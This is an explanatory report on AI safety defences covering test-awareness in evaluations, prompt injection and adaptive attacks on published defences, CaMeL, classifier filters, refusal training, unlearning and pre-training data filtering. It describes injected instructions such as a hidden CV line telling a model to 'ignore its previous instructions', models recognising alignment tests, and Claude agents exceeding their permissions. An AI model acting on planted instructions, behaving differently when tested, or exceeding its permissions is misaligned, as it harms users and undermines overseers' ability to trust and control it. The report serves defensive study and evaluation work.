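Researchers could apply OpenAI and Apollo's method to both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, raising and lowering the models' recognition that they are being tested. The improvement would be largely real if Mythos 5.2 still behaved much better than Mythos 5 with recognition suppressed in both, but not if its misconduct rose back towards 39%. Altering the written reasoning may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise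 was for. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Researchers could also steer the model's internal activity as a second check, though this may affect more than recognition.

Examining only the scenarios that a model fails to recognise as tests is less informative. If the model recognises 96% of 1,000 scenarios, only 40 remain. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misconduct in such cases could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Those 40 may also be unusual, for instance because they aroused no suspicion only by offering little temptation.

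Anthropic could also repeat its experiment by training both versions from the same starting copy and measuring how often each recognizes tests as well as how often it misbehaves. If the version trained on more exercises misbehaved less but recognized tests no more often, test recognition would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

Records of real work would be the most direct evidence. Anthropic's monitors now cover nearly all its internal use of agents, so the company could compare how often each model exceeds its permissions on similar jobs, while other software blocks the harmful actions. It would have to allow for newer models getting harder work, and its monitors would have to assess what a model did without relying on the model's explanation of why. That may become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties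 that allow monitors to catch misconduct are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the institute had expected.

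## Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

In the incidents of July 2026, Claude models exceeded their limits without anyone urging them to. An agent can also do harm because a stranger has planted an instruction in something it reads. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate, who has no access to the software, adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model obeys, the candidate has controlled its decision.

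This is prompt injection. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The damage here is one wasted interview, but it could be much worse if the agent can send email or make payments, because the attacker then has some control over those tools.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

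The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, an older fault in websites that has the same cause. A website with this fault pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, into a database command. A visitor who types database code instead can make the database run it.

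Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately. What the command will do is fixed before the text is added, so the database treats the text as data, such as a surname, whatever it contains. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

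He argues that this fix has no equivalent in a language model. Running a command and storing a value are different operations in a database, so software can keep them apart. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token, and applies it to both instructions and data. Developers can label each piece of text with its source, but the labels are also input to the same network, and the model has to learn to treat text according to its label.

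David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using powers they don't have themselves. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this flaw in language models. He advises developers to limit the possible damage with ordinary software, and not to use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

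### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers have nevertheless tried to train models to make the distinction. They teach models to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above web pages, files and tool results. The training examples put these sources in conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to write a poem instead, and the model should summarise the page. The model has to learn which sources are entitled to change the task, rather than to ignore every command in a document, because a user may want help following the instructions in a recipe.

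*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an early result for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent uses simulated email, banking and similar tools, and some of the material it reads contains an attack. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before training, 0.91% after supervised fine-tuning, and 0% after a further round of preference training. The model also completed slightly more of the users' tasks, up from 25% to 28%, so the drop in successful attacks didn't come from completing fewer tasks.

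The percentages imply about 330 attempts, so the measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9% at 95% confidence. The starting rate may also have been low because the model was too weak to finish many tasks, including the attacker's. A bigger problem with the test is that the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt the attack to the defence.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

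In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, observes how the defended model responds, and varies the most promising attempts. In some experiments the program was a language model that learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

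The defences failed in much the same way despite their different designs:

- Two of them change the prompt, by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. Against adaptive attacks they rose above 95%.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of attacks. Its rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four use a separate detector to flag suspicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.
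- MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The remaining defences did no better. Some of them, however, address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and are better grouped with filters on dangerous requests.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, which is the usual standard in computer security. They gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of detectors, let them see how confident the detector was, so these percentages don't predict how often a criminal would succeed. By the standard they used, a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence is secure.

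### Training against an attacker that also learns

The study doesn't show that all training must fail. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave no lasting protection. Training did produce meaningful robustness when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop. In that case the developer looks for the weights that minimise

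average over tasks of [largest loss that any attack in A can cause]

where A is the set of attacks the attacker may use. After each change to the weights, the attacker looks for the new weakest point, so the model can't succeed by memorising a list. The protection extends only to attacks in A, however. For images, A might contain every change below a certain size. Nobody can define a similar set for all the ways of phrasing a misleading email.

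OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a large attempt at this kind of training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models. It controls one piece of what an agent will read, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing to read. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

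GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of unfamiliar test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks while training GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities.

GPT-5.6 resisted some attacks much better than others. GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time when a user openly tried to override higher-ranking instructions. The average rate was 3.77% when the instruction was in material the agent read, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The second case may be harder because the agent has to use some of the material for its task while disregarding the rest.

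OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so the failure rate fell further, from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, only about threefold. One plausible reason for the difference is that the first test uses the same family of attackers as the training. OpenAI also describes the version of Astra in the Gray Swan test as "safeguards-enabled", so training may not account for all of that fall.

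### What the rates of 2026 mean

The published rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether other safeguards are running. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a separate article, for Opus 4.8 in a browser. The Decoder reports the results for Opus 5, and OpenAI's system card covers the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeed |
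|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment, no safeguards | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, no safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
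| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 8.5% within 15 |

Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so the last three rows are more reliable for comparing models from one company than for ranking the two companies. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on the test and Opus 5 scored 2.0%, which suggests Anthropic's models are improving too.

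The results for Opus 4.6 show why the success rate for a single attempt can be misleading. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so almost every attempt must have failed in some scenarios, while attempts in others succeeded quickly. An attacker who can choose the target will look for scenarios where attempts succeed quickly.

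No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% for attacks like those in the test, and attackers can use other kinds. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular system, and it worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

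### Following one email through CaMeL

Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Developers can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey hidden instructions, and design the software to limit the harm when it does. The NCSC post recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the privileges its owner would give the stranger.

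That rule would prevent the assistant from doing much with the email. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is more flexible. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request but never the untrusted material, and a reading model reads that material but has no tools. Five of CaMeL's designers later worked on the study of the twelve defences, which did not include CaMeL.

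Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model turns the request into a short program. It fetches the last email, asks the reading model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
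3. The reading model extracts an address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

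Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the email, and the program has no step that forwards anything. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can only return an address. If it returns the stranger's address, the interpreter finds that the recipient isn't trusted and asks the user before sending the reminder.

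Willison's original design would have stopped the forwarding but not the wrong address, a gap that would be more serious if the user had asked to send Bob a confidential document. CaMeL's designers closed it with the tags, known as capabilities, which record where each value came from and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun without the policies that rely on these tags, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the policies on, every attack failed.

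CaMeL leaves the models' weights unchanged, so it suits companies that can't retrain the model they use, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. It is also more selective than a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email permits it to any address, whereas CaMeL can allow or block each message depending on where the recipient's address came from.

### What CaMeL costs and what it can't check

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL than without any defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found a substantial drop in completed tasks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, and a smaller further drop when CaMeL also covered the messages between them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The rival system finished 59 but let a few attacks through. Running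 this test required adapting CaMeL's software, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

This zero has a different basis from the zero for Opus 5. A test can only sample attacks, but CaMeL's interpreter applies its policy to every action, including those resulting from attacks nobody has thought of. The protection holds as long as the interpreter has no bugs and the policy is right. Users or their employers have to write and update these policies. If a policy sends too many decisions to users, they start approving requests without reading them.

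Some tasks also require an agent to take instructions from a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that, with policies off, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. CaMeL's guarantees exclude this kind of task because the user has handed control to whoever wrote the file. A policy can still block a particular payment, but tags can't show whether the user would have wanted it.

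CaMeL checks actions, so it does little about false information. If the email gives the wrong time for the meeting and the user asks for a summary, the summary can repeat the error without breaking any policy. A hidden instruction could also make the reading model leave out an important paragraph. Training helps here because a reading model trained to resist such instructions will return fewer false values for the interpreter to pass on.

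*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to enforce rules about the whole job, such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". CaMeL checks each action when it is about to happen and has no natural way to enforce such rules. Its checks may also reveal a missing approval only at the last step, after the agent has worked for hours on the rest. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of every route it could take and checks the rules before the first action. If a route breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that route and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

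Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper that describes several simpler designs, all of which make an agent safer by preventing it from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Software that only books meeting rooms loses little from this restriction, but a general assistant loses a lot because its main appeal is that it can respond to whatever it finds.

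### Are general safeguards impossible?

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier calls general safeguards "impossible with today's LLMs". Later he is less certain. He writes that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them, or whether a model that receives commands and untrusted text through the same channel could ever be immune.

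The later passage fits the evidence better. Repeated successful attacks show that existing models are vulnerable, but they don't prove that every possible set of weights would be. Lower attack rates can't prove that a model is secure, either. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports progress in its title, but a model can resist far more attacks than its predecessor and still fall to an untried one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI later reduced it a great deal.

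Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, do prove an impossibility, but for a narrow class of defences. They consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, and show that it can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

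The proof also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it has no gaps. For example, suppose every prompt is a number between 0 and 1 that also measures the harm it causes, and anything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the limit.

But in the same example, a wrapper could replace every number x above 0.5 with 1 − x. This mapping is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt above 0.5 safe. Only a prompt at exactly 0.5 is not made safe, and a developer can set the limit cautiously enough that such a prompt does no harm.

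A second theorem covers more serious failures. It shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if

G > ℓ × (K + 1)

Here G is how steeply harm rises at the boundary, ℓ is the most harm can change per unit of distance the wrapper moves a prompt, and K limits how far apart the wrapper can move two neighbouring prompts. In the example all three equal 1, so the condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

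The experiments don't show much about how often the condition holds in practice. In the main ones, the "defence" left every prompt unchanged, so the unsafe prompts stayed unsafe. A more informative test on GPT-3.5 Turbo used a wrapper that moved prompts in directions that barely reduced harm. The theorem predicted that three of the 82 points on a grid would remain unsafe, and they did. A wrapper that could make large enough jumps, and so wasn't continuous, left no unsafe points on the same grid.

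Real defences often make such jumps. A filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one, for example, is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. In that version, a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Merging prompts this way is hardly a drawback if the wrapper replaces an attack with a harmless message.

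Bhatt and colleagues state that their results don't rule out training, changes to the architecture, filters on outputs or human review. Adversarial training changes the model that receives the prompt, so the theorem doesn't limit how well it can work. The theorem also doesn't apply to CaMeL, which gives the reading model the hostile text unaltered and restricts what can happen afterwards.

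## Keeping dangerous knowledge from users

CaMeL protects a user from strangers, but developers also have to protect the public from a small number of their users. Limits on an agent's tools help much less with that, because someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need only the text of an answer. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (O'Brien, Casper et al., *Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

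A developer can train the model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge, put a filter around the model, try to erase the knowledge, or keep it separate from the start. How well each method works depends heavily on who controls the weights.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is ordinary post-training on dangerous requests paired with refusals, and on harmless requests about similar subjects paired with helpful answers. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) gives before-and-after figures for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters.

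Scale used its own benchmark, FORTRESS, which contains 500 dangerous requests, many of them disguised, and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. The benchmark covers threats to national security and public safety in general, so the scores don't show results for biological weapons separately. Scale first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it further, partly on pairs of better and worse answers.

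| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with reasoning on | Risk score (lower is better) | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all training | 15.3 | 12.5% |

The first five points of improvement added no refusals, while the next 5.5 points added about 22 among the 500 harmless requests. Most people would hardly notice, because they rarely ask anything that looks like a request for a weapon, but a virologist might notice every day. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions didn't fall.

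Reasoning lowered the risk score more than training did. With reasoning off, training cut the score from 56.4 to 38.1, while turning reasoning on in the untrained model cut it to 25.8. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money would therefore lose more safety than this training added.

Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells post-training as a service. Its staff built both the benchmark and some of the training data. Scale announced the work as part of a partnership with NVIDIA in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), without disclosing who paid for it. A model trained on one company's idea of a dangerous request may also improve more on that company's test than on others.

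Even if it produced better results, refusal training would leave the knowledge in the weights. Refusals often depend on the first few words of an answer, and training doesn't reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero.

### Filters on the conversation

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate networks that block dangerous exchanges whether or not the main model refuses. Their "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is acceptable, not the document that describes Claude's character. Language models generate examples from the rules, and the classifiers learn from those examples to tell permitted from forbidden content.

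The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. Anthropic reported that experts tested a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a more practical version refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled real conversations (19 conversations) and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

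Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter run with much less computation. Their classifier judges each answer as the model writes it, together with the question. They also added a first stage that uses little computation to check every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

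In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe, which uses the thousands of internal numbers that the main model already computes for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total over several tokens suggests harmful content. For a medium-sized open model, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

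Training the probe posed a problem, because each example has one label for the whole conversation but the probe has to judge the text as it appears. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that paragraph. The team instead weights each position in the text by

exp(z at that position) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

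where z is the probe's smoothed total. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can treat the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm can stop an answer.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores. The combination works well partly because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers agreed more closely.

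Anthropic tested four versions of the filter by paying people to look for ways past them. In the table, a failure is serious if one approach got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
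| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first version added the 23.7% measured in 2025, the last one adds less than 1%. That reduction is beyond doubt, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. There were so few failures that a difference as large as the one between the first and last rows would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the versions were equally robust. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version, and none of them found an approach that worked on all eight questions. Paid testers of the third version didn't find one either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

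A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If attempts to build weapons are very rare, nearly all of those refusals affect innocent users. They probably affect some users more than others, since the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did. The 0.05% rate can't be compared with Scale's 12.5%, which comes from requests chosen because they resemble dangerous ones.

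A filter can also fail because it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Testing a classifier for thousands of hours can't reveal this kind of fault, so developers also need to check regularly that every route to the model passes through the filter.

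### Erasing knowledge after training

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, so that no prompt can bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods. It uses one set of texts the model should forget and another it should retain, and compares the model's internal activity on each text before and after training. Training penalises any change in activity on the texts to retain, and pushes activity on the texts to forget towards a pattern at right angles to the original.

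Two lists of numbers are at right angles if multiplying them item by item and adding the products gives zero. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 12 − 12 = 0. If training succeeds, the later layers of the network can no longer detect the old pattern, so the model can't use it to answer.

On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, circuit breaking suppressed correct answers more effectively than keeping the subject out of the training data. But the protection quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Such articles contain little or nothing that would teach a model specialised virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

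Other methods have the same weakness. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies from 2024 to 2026 to support its conclusion that current unlearning fails after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. That would explain the results, because a small change that blocks access to a fact lowers the training loss just as much as a large one that destroys it.

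For a developer, the difference between blocking knowledge and removing it matters most if someone else can retrain the model. If users can only send prompts, blocking may be nearly as good as removal, as long as the block also resists unusual prompts.

### Leaving the knowledge out

To find out what a model is like if it never learns the material, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first had a language model compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific papers related to biological threats. A simple text search then flagged as suspicious any training document with at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents passed.

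In the strictest version, the team removed every suspicious document, between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, the team used a small classifier to recheck suspicious documents in the last phase of training and put back those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The standard test can overstate what a model knows. It has four choices per question, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of ability outside biology.

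The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get, because the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and these cover only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge. Nobody has measured how much such material a determined group would need.

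Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied documents. The team points out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the model can explain a document that the person couldn't have understood alone.

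They also tried to strengthen the effect by training models on false information about the subject. The training gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores, possibly because even false text about biology taught them to guess better.

Filtering may be less effective for larger models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weak by the standards of 2025, and the tests measured recall of facts, not the ability to work them out. A leading model that knows general biology well might reconstruct some of what the filter removed. Anthropic (2025) filtered its own pre-training data for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported a 33% relative drop in accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured against random guessing. If guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 40%, for instance, the filtered model would score about 35%,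 keeping two-thirds of the advantage over guessing.

The method also works only for some faults. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can show without special knowledge. If they are right, a developer can't prevent flattery or blackmail by deleting examples of them from the pre-training data, and may need to keep some examples so that the model can recognise what to avoid.

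### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data also withholds that knowledge from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. A company could train one model with the material and another without it, but few could afford to pre-train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), for getting both models from one training run. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

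GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of a transformer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model predicts it with both its general weights and the virology module. The software freezes the general weights for some or all of the resulting updates, so these updates mainly change the module, and knowledge of virology accumulates there. On general text, the software sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory.

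The team trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject has its own module, which can be on or off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

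The researchers also fine-tuned the reduced models on the missing subjects, as an attacker might. The GRAM models resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data. Models treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, recovered almost to the level of a model trained on everything.

GRAM has a further advantage if the developer can't identify all the sensitive text, which is likely with web data. A filter lets unlabelled virology through as general text. GRAM keeps every module switched on for unlabelled text, so the virology module can absorb much of what the labels missed. When the team took the labels off half of the training data, deleting the module removed more knowledge than filtering did.

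The gap between models with and without a module widened as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the team compared each model with an ordinary one of the same size. A large model without its virology module still predicted virology text better than a small one without its module. Safety depends on the absolute amount of dangerous knowledge left in a model, and that amount rose with size.

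Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists other limits. The company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a laboratory task. Some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. No one has worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant either. Post-training normally updates all the weights, so training on a few virology examples at that stage might store some of that knowledge in weights the developer can't delete.

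### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through the developer's service.

| Method | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops many requests, and the developer can keep improving it | Useful to an operator who wants it, but others can train it away |
| Filters | Cheap, hard to get past and quick to update | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
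| Unlearning | May hold if users can't retrain the model | Brief retraining restores the knowledge |
| Filtered pre-training data | Still works if the other safeguards fail, but honest researchers lose the knowledge too | Withstands much more retraining than the methods above |
| Removable modules | Vetted users can have the knowledge back | The developer can delete a module before release, though nobody has tried this with a leading model |

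The developer of a hosted model can use several of these methods together. Suppose that a model wrongly answers 15 of every 100 disguised dangerous requests and that a filter misses one harmful answer in 100. If the failures were independent, only 15 requests in 10,000 would get through. The true figure would be higher, because an attacker looks for requests that defeat both. But the attacker has to try them on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice the attempts, close the account and retrain the filter. For a hosted model, a good filter probably reduces the risk more than further refusal training would, and blocks fewer harmless requests.

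A model trained on filtered data can still use sensitive information in documents it is given. This is a weakness, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest the developer could make use of it by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is logged in. That would serve much the same purpose as a removable module, without a new kind of pre-training.

An attacker with an open-weight model can experiment in private indefinitely and use techniques invented after its release. Refusal training is still useful in such models. Scale gives the example of a defence agency analyst who runs a model on a network with no outside connection, and therefore without a provider's filter. The agency wants the model to refuse dangerous requests and has no reason to remove that training. Someone who does want to remove it can do so cheaply, as happened with Llama 2-Chat 70B.

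To guard against such a person, the developer has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Data filtering and modules can both do this, but they have to be in place before pre-training begins. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pay for pre-training again to add either one. Otherwise, the remaining safe choice is to keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service with filters.

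Other developers' choices limit how much a hosted model's filter achieves. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind the best hosted ones. If a downloadable model with the same knowledge appears within a year, someone the filter has blocked can use that model instead.
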